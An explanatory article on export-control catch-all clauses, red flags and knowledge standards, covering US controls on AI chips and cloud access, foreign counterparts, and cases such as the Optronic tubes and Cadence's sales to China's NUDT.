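# Export-control red flags and catch-all end-use clauses, and how they have worked for AI chips and cloud access

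## What are export controls, and how do they apply to AI chips?

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale and transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Governments usually start with a control list of items that need a licence because of their technical characteristics. But an ordinary valve or computer that is on no list may still end up in a missile programme, so governments also use catch-all clauses, which require a licence for a sale that would not otherwise need one, because of the item's intended use or user. Red flags are circumstances in a transaction that give reason to suspect a forbidden use, user or destination, and a seller who notices one must inquire before going ahead. Governments developed both tools mainly with weapons programmes in mind. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run AI systems,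 and civilian and military laboratories may want exactly the same ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). People often call these the rules on dual-use goods, which BIS explains in *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* are goods that have civilian uses but could also serve terrorists, armed forces or builders of weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some military ones that do not warrant control under the separate US arms regulations.

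AI chips are dual-use, since the same chips that run chatbots and online shops also have military uses. BIS repeated its military reasons for controlling them in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), writing that China uses such chips to speed up military planning and decisions, run autonomous systems, and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

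### Item, destination, user and use

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the EAR's ten general prohibitions, a company may proceed without one unless the regulations affirmatively require it. BIS suggests that exporters ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A further question is what else the company does, since financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project can break the rules even when the company ships nothing itself.

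Licence requirements under the US control list, the Commerce Control List, depend on both the item and its destination. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a stated reason for control, such as regional stability. The seller finds the entry that fits the product, then checks whether that reason triggers a licence requirement for the destination country. A machine that needs a licence for China may well not need one for Canada. Goods that fall under the EAR but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence.

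Controls on users and uses apply in addition to the rules on items and destinations. BIS may require a licence for an EAR99 item because a particular company is buying it, or because the buyer means to put it into a missile. Under these controls, what the seller knows can also matter. General Prohibition Five, on forbidden end uses and end users, covers someone who "knowingly" exports. General Prohibition One, on listed items and destinations, has no such condition, so a company that ships a controlled chip to Beijing without a licence has broken the rule even if nobody at the company had checked whether the chip was controlled. Licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for sales that meet set conditions, apply mostly to the item-and-destination rules and seldom lift a prohibition based on use.

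To get a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and identifies the parties and the intended use. BIS then decides together with other agencies. Whether it is likely to approve depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS normally refuses, while under "case-by-case" review the application has a real chance. Two products that both need a licence for China may therefore have very different chances of getting one.

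The best-known control on users is the Entity List. It names foreign parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications, and licence exceptions are almost never available. The licence requirement applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides on changes to the list. It can add names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

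A list of names is easy to check, but a listed firm can get around it by setting up a company under a new name. BIS has tried two remedies. It can list an address without a name when several listed firms share the address or when BIS does not know who is operating there. In September 2025 it also published a rule to extend the limits to affiliates of listed firms, but it suspended the rule within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

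For AI chips, the more important grouping is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists China in this group, along with Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and others. BIS takes the list from the State Department, whose version prevails if the two differ. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "D:5 or Macau".

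D:5 began as a list of places, but BIS now uses it to classify companies too. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company itself is elsewhere. This includes a Chinese group's subsidiary in Frankfurt. A seller of advanced chips therefore still has to find out who owns the customer while the affiliates rule is suspended.

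### How BIS classifies an AI chip

Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. The entry has little to do with what a chip is for and a great deal to do with how fast it does one kind of arithmetic, the multiply-accumulate step (D = A × B + C) that makes up most of the work in a neural network. BIS defines the measure, total processing performance (TPP), in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

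TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores, and if it has several modes, the highest score counts.

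The American chip designer Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers on its H200 data-centre chip. A footnote on the datasheet from Nvidia (2023) adds that this is "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the peak rate by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit mode gives the same TPP (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8). In the 64-bit mode that physicists and engineers favour, the chip manages 67 trillion operations per second, a TPP of only 4,288. The H200 far exceeds the control threshold because of its speed at the short-number arithmetic used for AI.

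A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a lower TPP can also qualify if its performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic.

| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
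| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its logic covers about 270 square millimetres or less. Without a density test, a designer could split one forbidden chip into several small ones and sell them together.

Even this very technical entry depends partly on how makers present their chips. It excludes chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, so two chips with similar scores may get different treatment. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

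Few customers buy bare chips, so the controls also cover products that contain them. Computers with 3A090 chips have their own entry, 4A090, and BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to other entries to cover products that would otherwise face less strict controls. The usual example is a server under 5A992.z. The .z paragraph covers a server only if 3A090 covers its chip.

Exporters need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national-security, missile and arms-embargo concerns. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since November 2026 exporters have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the chips are for a US-owned company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose these five for their risk of diversion, which is the movement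 of a lawfully sold item to an unauthorised user, use or place.

### The chip rules since 2022

In October 2022 BIS introduced the first controls on advanced computing chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A second rule with the same title (2023) rewrote the 3A090 thresholds and created the .z paragraphs in October 2023. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also issued a due-diligence rule (2025) for chip factories and packagers that month. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), BIS began reviewing licence applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they would be denied. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and extended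 licensing to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

### From the designer to the remote tenant

An AI chip passes through many companies before anyone trains a model on it, and the EAR still apply to it abroad. BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country (changes of end use or end user). Its foreign direct product rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. Each hand-over may need its own licence, and the company passing on the chip has to judge the final use from its own position in the supply chain.

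The designer knows the chip best, and everyone later in the supply chain relies on its datasheet for the TPP. It knows less about the final users. It may know its biggest customers well, but when it sells through server makers and distributors, it learns about other customers mostly from what those companies report.

A foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, has the complete layout of a chip but may know almost nothing about where it will end up. So that foundries and packaging companies don't have to guess how a chip will be used, BIS requires them to presume that any advanced logic chip they export is a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so with a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer or, under certain conditions on who packages the chip and where, by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can estimate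 the count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the transistor density of its process; at 100 million per square millimetre, the limit is reached at 300 square millimetres. An end user's word alone is not enough. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that face a licence requirement.

The packager joins the silicon to its memory, so it can often tell an AI processor from a phone chip, but it can't tell whether the processor is for a university or an army. The server maker then builds H200s into machines that hold four or eight of them. Its order lists a name, a quantity and a delivery address. If the buyer runs its own data centre, those details may largely show who will use the chips and where.

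If the buyer is a distributor, the seller loses track of the goods at the next sale. BIS recommends that sellers ask a customer whether it will use the goods itself, keep them in stock, resell them (and to whom), or rent out computing power. Sellers should also ask for the installation address and the location of the ultimate parent company, according to BIS. The seller has no other way to learn these things, and a dishonest customer can easily give false answers.

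The data centre operator is the first party that can see the machines at work. It knows how much power they draw and who has access to the racks. But the operator often doesn't own the servers, so BIS suggests that sellers get written confirmation from the operator that the end user may operate at the site and that the site can run the equipment. The operator can confirm both, but it would not ordinarily know what the servers are computing.

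A cloud company that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning computing power that customers use remotely, has more information, including an account name, a payment record, and a log of how many chips the customer used and for how long. If a customer uses thousands of chips for several weeks, it is probably training a large model. It is much harder to tell whether the model will handle customer complaints or pick military targets unless the provider inspects the customer's data, which customers pay to keep private.

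Only the tenant knows what the work is for, and the tenant may never take delivery of any hardware. When an engineer in Shenzhen logs in to a server in Malaysia, for example, no chip crosses a border. The tenant may also be training the model for somebody else. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), therefore covers "direct or indirect access" to the computing power.

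## How does a catch-all clause work?

A catch-all clause requires a licence because of what an item is for or who will use it, even if the item is ordinary. *US Advisory on North Korea Ballistic Missile Procurement*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that most major countries have such a clause. It repeats an official US list of goods that North Korea often diverts to its missile programme, including a forestry vehicle with eight or nine axles that can carry and launch a ballistic missile. Requiring a licence for every logging truck would be impractical, but a catch-all clause lets a government require one from a seller who knows that the truck is going to a missile unit.

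Every catch-all clause has a scope (the items it covers), a set of forbidden uses or users, a trigger and a consequence. One example is the US missile clause, section 744.3 of the EAR, which appears in eCFR's *Control Policy*, the government's online copy of part 744. Its scope is any item subject to the EAR, including bolts and office computers. The forbidden uses include designing, building or repairing rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a country in group D:4. The trigger is that the seller knows, at the time of export, that the item will go to such a use. The consequence is that the seller needs a licence, which BIS refuses if it finds that the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation.

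A clause that covers every item has to be narrow in some other way, or even a pen maker would have to investigate its customers' customers. The missile clause covers a very wide range of items, but it applies only to sellers who know about the missile or whom BIS has warned. For military buyers in China, BIS has also limited the range of items to those on a special list.

### Knowledge, suspicion and notice

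If a clause applies only to sellers who know about the forbidden use, it poses little legal risk to honest sellers, but also little to sellers who avoid finding out. Prosecutors also have to prove what the seller knew. The US rules partly address this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of the forbidden use.

Some governments also cover sellers who have grounds for suspicion. Under EU law, an exporter who is aware that an unlisted item is intended for weapons of mass destruction must inform the authorities, and member states may extend that duty to exporters who have reason to believe it, as Sibylle Bauer of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI explains in *WMD-Related Dual-Use Trade Control Offences in the European Union* (2013). Under Britain's Export Control Order 2008, an exporter with grounds for suspecting such a use needs a licence unless it has made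 all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the suspicion is wrong, which gives a suspicious exporter a reason to investigate.

A government can also tell the seller that a particular sale needs a licence. The seller no longer has to guess, and officials can act on intelligence that no company could have. But officials must hear about the sale before the goods leave.

Cases based on a notice tend to be easier to prove in court than cases based on what the exporter found out for itself, according to *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019). Even so, European prosecutors rarely bring catch-all cases, because they have to link the goods to a weapons programme and the evidence is usually in the buyer's country, which is unwilling to help. Bauer describes a 2009 German trial over high-speed cameras and special detonators for Iran. The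 court dismissed some charges because it concluded that it could not prove that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme, but it still imposed a suspended sentence of 22 months for attempted support of nuclear weapons development and attempted brokering in breach of an embargo.

Notices can also fail. Bauer and Bromley mention cases in which prosecutors could not prove that the letter had arrived, and note that a court may find the wording too vague. In a large company, it may also be hard to show that a particular employee saw the letter.

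A British case from 2001, which Bauer recounts, illustrates this last problem. A metals firm, A. M. Castle & Co., applied for a licence to export 6061 T6 aluminium to Pakistan. This common alloy has a tensile strength of about 310 megapascals, below the 460 at which the international nuclear list starts to cover aluminium. The licensing authority refused because of the risk that the metal would end up in a weapons programme, but the company shipped it anyway. Prosecutors looked for someone to charge with knowingly exporting prohibited goods. The middleman had introduced the parties but had exported nothing. The salesman had made the sale, but there was no proof that anyone had shown him the refusal letter. The managing director had received the warning but had not acted as the exporter. That left only a strict-liability offence, which doesn't require proof of knowledge. The company pleaded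 guilty and paid a £1,000 fine plus £1,000 in costs.

### Iraq, Libya and the first clauses

Governments wrote most of these clauses after discovering how much their own companies had sold to weapons programmes in the 1980s. exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform* describes a German machine maker in which Iraq secretly acquired a half share in 1987. H+H made flow-forming machines, which produce thin-walled, pressure-resistant tubes, and later supplied Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment, components and expertise. In Libya, the German company Imhausen-Chemie helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which the Libyan government called a pharmaceutical factory. The affair became an international scandal in early 1989.

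Some of this trade had been legal. A Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, supplied chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government used as weapons against Iraq's Kurds. Bauer explains that the exports from the Netherlands broke no trade law at the time, so Dutch prosecutors later charged him with genocide and other international crimes. The courts acquitted him of genocide but convicted him under the law on crimes in wartime. Prosecutors had no lesser charge to bring, and officials could not have stopped the shipments by refusing a licence.

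In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Under the rules that followed in 1991, US exporters needed a licence for any item, listed or not, that they knew was for a missile project or for chemical or biological weapons. A similar rule for nuclear uses already existed. The clauses have been in part 744 of the EAR since the Commerce Department reorganised the regulations in 1996.

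Germany tightened its law in the same years and added end-use clauses to its foreign trade ordinance. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered one of them, section 5c, in a case involving Iran, *StB 27/09* (2010). The court also had to consider whether the export was liable to seriously endanger Germany's foreign relations. Bauer notes that until a reform in 2013, prosecutors had to prove such a danger before some export offences counted as crimes.

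The first common EU rules on dual-use goods took effect in 1995 and included a catch-all clause for weapons of mass destruction. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) extended the clause to military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The EU replaced that regulation in 2009 and again in 2021.

### The US clauses

The clauses in part 744 cover different weapons and have different triggers. The last column of the table completes the phrase "the seller knows that the item ...", except for support by US persons.

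| EAR section | Items | Forbidden use or user | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2, nuclear | Any item subject to the EAR | Nuclear explosives, nuclear sites without international safeguards, and sensitive fuel plants even with them, outside a list of exempt countries | "will be used directly or indirectly" |
| 744.3, missiles | Any item subject to the EAR | Rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more in group D:4; delivery of weapons of mass destruction almost anywhere | "will be used" |
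| 744.4, chemical and biological | Any item subject to the EAR | Chemical or biological weapons anywhere; some chemical plants | "will be used" |
| 744.5, naval reactors | Certain technology | Foreign maritime nuclear propulsion projects | "is for use in connection with" |
| 744.6, support by US persons | Items not subject to the EAR, and services | Weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence | Goods "will be used"; services "may assist or benefit" |
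| 744.21, military | Any item for Russia and Belarus; listed items for China and four other countries | Military end use or end user | "is intended, entirely or in part" |
| 744.22, military intelligence | Any item subject to the EAR | Military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries | "is intended, entirely or in part" |

The missile clause can also require a licence when the seller lacks information, but only if the seller knows that the item is for a rocket or drone in a D:4 country. The seller then needs a licence if it cannot find out the range of the rocket or drone, or whether it will carry weapons of mass destruction.

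The military clause applies even to goods that are only partly for a military purpose. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines military end use as building an item into military equipment, or using anything that supports or contributes to the operation, upkeep, development or production of such equipment. Military end users include the armed services, the national police and any company whose activities are intended to support a military end use, such as a civilian engineering firm that repairs tanks under contract.

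For China, however, the clause covers only certain items on the control list. The Chinese army can buy an EAR99 product, one that matches no entry on the list, without a licence under this section. For Russia and Belarus, the clause covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS also publishes a list of military end users but warns that it is not exhaustive for companies inside the countries concerned. A seller to an unlisted company in China still has to judge whether the company is a military end user. If the company is outside those countries, the clause applies only if BIS has listed it.

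A separate, stricter clause for military intelligence covers any item subject to the EAR, including the EAR99 goods that the Chinese army may buy. BIS introduced it in January 2021, after Congress told the president in 2018 to control Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) reports that BIS has since warned cloud providers that helping Chinese companies train AI models may trigger catch-all clauses.

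The rule on US persons applies even if no American product is involved. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids them to "support" the listed weapons and intelligence uses without a licence. Support includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries, financing, transporting, servicing and negotiating. An American in Dubai who arranges a loan for a missile factory needs a licence, even if every machine in the factory is Chinese. For services, the person only has to know that the work "may assist or benefit" the forbidden use, a much lower standard than knowing that a particular valve will go into a particular missile. BIS spelled out the meaning of support and added military intelligence to the listed uses in March 2021, according to the law firm BCLP's note *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*.

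BIS often refuses licences under these clauses. It reviews missile, chemical and biological cases case by case but refuses any export that would make a material contribution to the weapons. It presumes denial for military end users in China. For Russia and Belarus, it generally refuses outright but reviews EAR99 food and medicine case by case.

BIS has since used the same method for purposes other than weapons. Section 744.23 covers supercomputers and chip factories, and the November 2026 rule covers data centres that rent out computing power.

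### "Is informed" notices

Most of the US clauses have a second paragraph that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for a specific export, or for specified items going to a particular end user. BIS can do this when there is an "unacceptable risk" of forbidden use or diversion, without showing that the buyer will misuse the goods. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice. It can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. If the goods are already at sea, the exporter may not take the transaction any further without a licence. The main clause still binds a company that has heard nothing from BIS.

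The first US restriction on AI chips for China came in this form. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed a new licence requirement, effective at once, on its A100 and H100 chips going to China and Russia. The government cited the risk of military end use or diversion to a military end user. Officials did not have to show that any particular customer was building weapons, or first work out a technical definition of an AI chip. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government had to write separately to Nvidia's rival AMD, and a start-up with an equally fast chip would have been free to sell it. The general chip rules followed in October.

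BIS can also inform everyone at once by publishing the notice, as it did that October in the section on US persons. The notice requires US persons to get a licence before they ship or service items, even foreign-made ones, for factories in China that make advanced chips. It also covers some equipment for chip factories when the person does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. In the current eCFR text, the notice is far longer than the original clause on weapons. Legally it is a notice of a risk of support for weapons of mass destruction, but in practice it works as an ordinary export control on an industry.

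### Clauses in other countries

The US clauses now have counterparts in many countries, partly because of two international commitments. In December 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, adopted a statement on unlisted items. They agreed to require a licence for such an item when the government tells the exporter that it is or may be for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Each member defines "military end use" for itself.

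UN Security Council Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. It obliges every UN member to maintain effective export controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. But Bauer notes that it defines related materials as items that treaties, international arrangements or national control lists already cover. A state could therefore argue that the resolution does not oblige it to control unlisted goods. The resolution has still encouraged stronger controls, and the European Commission (2006) cited it when it proposed revising the EU's rules.

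The EU's current catch-all clause is Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). It covers weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs a licence once its government has told it that the item is or may be for one of these uses. If the exporter becomes aware of such a use on its own, it must notify the authorities, who may know more than it does and who decide whether to require a licence. A US exporter with the same knowledge needs a licence straight away.

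Under Article 9, a member state can control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. Under Article 10, another member state can rely on that national list to require a licence, by informing the exporter that the item may be for a use of concern. Bauer and Bromley found that, under the previous regulation, a notice to an exporter applied only in the country that issued it, so the exporter could avoid it by shipping from another member state.

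Critics also think the European triggers are too hard to meet. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a paper from a campaign coalition, argues that EU law sets a higher knowledge threshold than US law and requires less checking, and that exporters have managed to avoid knowing about the military use of their goods. It adds that Switzerland's dual-use rules have no knowledge-based clause for unlisted goods used in weapons production in embargoed countries.

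Britain kept the EU's basic structure after leaving, along with its own suspicion trigger for weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 it added China to the countries under its military end-use control.

Japan's reform, in force since October 2025, moved some of the work from the trade ministry to exporters. Previously, a company selling unlisted goods to most countries needed a licence under the conventional-weapons clause only if the ministry told it to get one. Exporters must now check the use and the user themselves for certain sensitive goods. The ministry can also send notices about exports to trusted partner countries, in case a buyer there plans to re-export the goods.

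China's clause is the broadest. Article 12 of its 2020 Export Control Law requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the goods may be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or may endanger China's "national security and interests". That last phrase could cover many ordinary sales. China also restricts exports to named users. In April 2026 it banned dual-use exports to seven European entities, according to Wikborg Rein (2026).

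Malaysia has applied a catch-all section directly to AI chips. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry relied on section 12, which normally requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item that it knows or reasonably suspects is for a restricted activity. Bauer notes that the Act allowed the death penalty for breaches that cause death.

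The Malaysian permit requirement covers a whole class of goods, whatever the exporter knows about the customer. In effect, the ministry used the catch-all section as a temporary control list, and said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the permanent one. Many chips pass through Malaysia, and this approach was quicker than amending the list. It also meant officials did not have to prove what a freight company suspected.

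### The Optronic tubes

In early April 2003, 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes were loaded onto a French ship in Hamburg, according to a *Spiegel* report cited in The Irish Times' *German held over suspect nuclear link with N Korea*. The exporter was Optronic, a small company in south-western Germany run by Hans-Werner Truppel. The shipping papers listed China as the destination. Prosecutors believed the tubes were for North Korea, where they could be made into parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

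The German government vetoed the shipment as the tubes were being loaded, but the ship sailed anyway. German intelligence alerted the French authorities, who ordered the captain to unload the containers in Egypt, and the tubes were taken off at Damietta. By then, the veto alone apparently could not have stopped them. Space War reported that German intelligence warned the following month of North Korean buyers operating through companies in China and Singapore.

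Prosecutors charged Truppel and two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that the cargo was 214 tubes, said to be for the Chinese aircraft industry, a claim the prosecution called implausible. Nuclear experts estimated that North Korea could have used the tubes in centrifuges to enrich roughly 10 kilograms of uranium in two years. Truppel faced up to 15 years in prison.

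OODA Loop (2003) describes a charge of failing to obtain a government permit, so prosecutors did not have to establish where the tubes were going. Their spokesman conceded in Irish Examiner's *Germany investigates illegal aluminum deal* that North Korea was only "a hypothesis right now", but said that the company had acted without permission whether the buyer was North Korean or Chinese. If the tubes were unlisted, as ordinary aluminium tubes are, this argument depends on the government having told the exporter that it needed a permit. Without that notice, prosecutors would have had to prove that Truppel knew about the centrifuges.

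Truppel's lawyers also said that the authorities had initially given the Hamburg firm approval and that it had run into trouble only later, and they accused the government of entrapment. The court dismissed this at once. Early approval would not be unusual for unlisted goods, since customs officers have no reason to hold them until somebody raises a concern about the end use. This is why the date and wording of a notice matter so much.

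The seizure kept these tubes from North Korea, but German law could not stop sales from elsewhere. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005), citing former US officials in a Japanese newspaper, reported that North Korea had acquired 150 tons of aluminium pipe from Russia, nearly seven times the weight of the Hamburg cargo. US analysts concluded that North Korea had imported enough tubes for 4,000 centrifuges, according to 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013). In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with what looked like thousands of centrifuges.

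## When does the law treat a seller as knowing?

Most of the US catch-all clauses apply only to a seller who knows about the forbidden use, and few buyers disclose such a use. Section 772.1 of the EAR therefore defines knowledge broadly. It includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. For example, a sales manager disregards a known fact by filing away an email that mentions a rocket programme, and avoids learning one by asking the customer to keep the project's name out of emails.

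The "high probability" standard comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. That law has used it since 1988, largely against companies that pay bribes through agents, and the EAR have used it since 1996, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University. In a letter in BIS's *Record of Comments*, the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, noted that the anti-bribery law does not count mere negligence as knowledge and argued that the same limit applies to exports. On that reading, a seller who carelessly missed the signs did not "know", although the EAR list "reason to know" as a variant of the term.

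### BIS's six steps

BIS explains how companies should act under this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. The guidance has six steps:

1. Look for red flags, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's needs.
2. If there is a red flag, inquire about the end use, the end user or the destination.
3. Do not self-blind. A company must not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for example by having its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.
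4. Train employees to handle red flags, and make sure that what they learn reaches senior officials who can evaluate it.
5. Re-evaluate everything after the inquiry. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. A company that proceeds without one runs the risk that BIS will find it had knowledge.
6. If concerns remain, drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

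A mundane explanation can resolve a red flag. In a 2004 draft of the guidance, BIS gave the example of a customer who suddenly changes the delivery address. The seller could resolve the red flag by establishing that a fire had recently damaged the original site.

Without a red flag, an exporter generally has no duty to verify what the customer says. It can rely on the customer's stated end use and repeat it in export documents. The exceptions are express requirements elsewhere in the EAR, such as the rule that foundries must apply a presumption to advanced chips.

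Under this arrangement, an ordinary exporter does not have to investigate every buyer, but it can also benefit from asking few questions. The duty to inquire depends on "information that comes to your firm", and a company that has always asked its customers very little will receive little. The ban on self-blinding is harder to apply to such a company, which has not obviously cut off any information, than to one that used to ask about end use and then stopped, or that told its staff not to write the answers down.

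### Whose knowledge counts, and for what

BIS cautions in its guidance that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed to a firm", so the law may treat the company as knowing what the employee knew. This could matter in a case like A. M. Castle's, where the managing director received the warning and a salesman made the sale.

The limits of this knowledge standard are less clear. Discussing a BIS case against the company Amplifier Research, Export Law Blog objected that the EAR do not explain when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. In another case, GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip-off that the recipient may never have read is enough to show that an exporter knew its actions were illegal.

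Knowledge also matters after the goods have shipped. General Prohibition Ten forbids many dealings with an item by anyone who knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. The corresponding offence, section 764.2(e), reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Final Rule for Voluntary Self-Disclosure Procedures*, covers buying, storing, using, selling, lending, transporting, financing and servicing the item, among other things. A technician who learns that a machine reached a military laboratory illegally therefore may not repair it without authorisation, even if the repair would otherwise be lawful.

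BIS can impose civil penalties for breaking the item-and-destination rules regardless of what the company knew. If a rule depends on knowledge, awareness of a high probability is enough. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Suppose an exporter is nearly certain that its pumps are going to a missile factory but does not know that the law restricts such sales. BIS could fine the company, but prosecutors would struggle to convict it.

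### Cadence Design Systems

Cadence, based in San Jose, California, sells hardware and software for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which operates under the country's Central Military Commission. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because it used American parts to build supercomputers. US officials believed that these machines supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Some of Cadence's products were EAR99 and others came under lightly controlled entries, but after the listing any sale to NUDT needed a licence.

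BIS did not add the name of Cadence's customer, Central South CAD Center (CSCC), to the Entity List until June 2022, so a search for that name during the years of the sales would have found nothing. But Cadence's own records contained signs that CSCC was tied to NUDT. CSCC's address, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, closely resembled 54 Deya Road, an address on NUDT's campus. Its listed contacts were NUDT professors with NUDT email addresses, and some contracts named NUDT as the party. Cadence technicians installed equipment on the campus, at addresses that differed from those on the purchase orders, and knew that the campus was a military site with strict security rules. In at least one training session, Cadence had told employees to report customers with direct military involvement or a known prohibited address.

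Several employees in China helped hide the customer's identity. On the day BIS listed NUDT, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to it would need licences. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The following January, an account executive and an NUDT professor agreed to carry on under the CSCC name. In 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that linked CSCC to the People's Liberation Army and resend it without the reference. In 2020, commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of the account executive's pay.

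Some of these employees concealed the connection from compliance staff, which until 2019 consisted of one export control officer for the whole company. Cadence still accepted responsibility for its employees' actions.

Cadence's compliance department discovered the problem in 2020, when changes to the military end-use clause prompted it to review Chinese customers. Its staff found no public record that CSCC existed, but they found the NUDT email addresses and evidence of hardware on the campus. Cadence ended the relationship in September.

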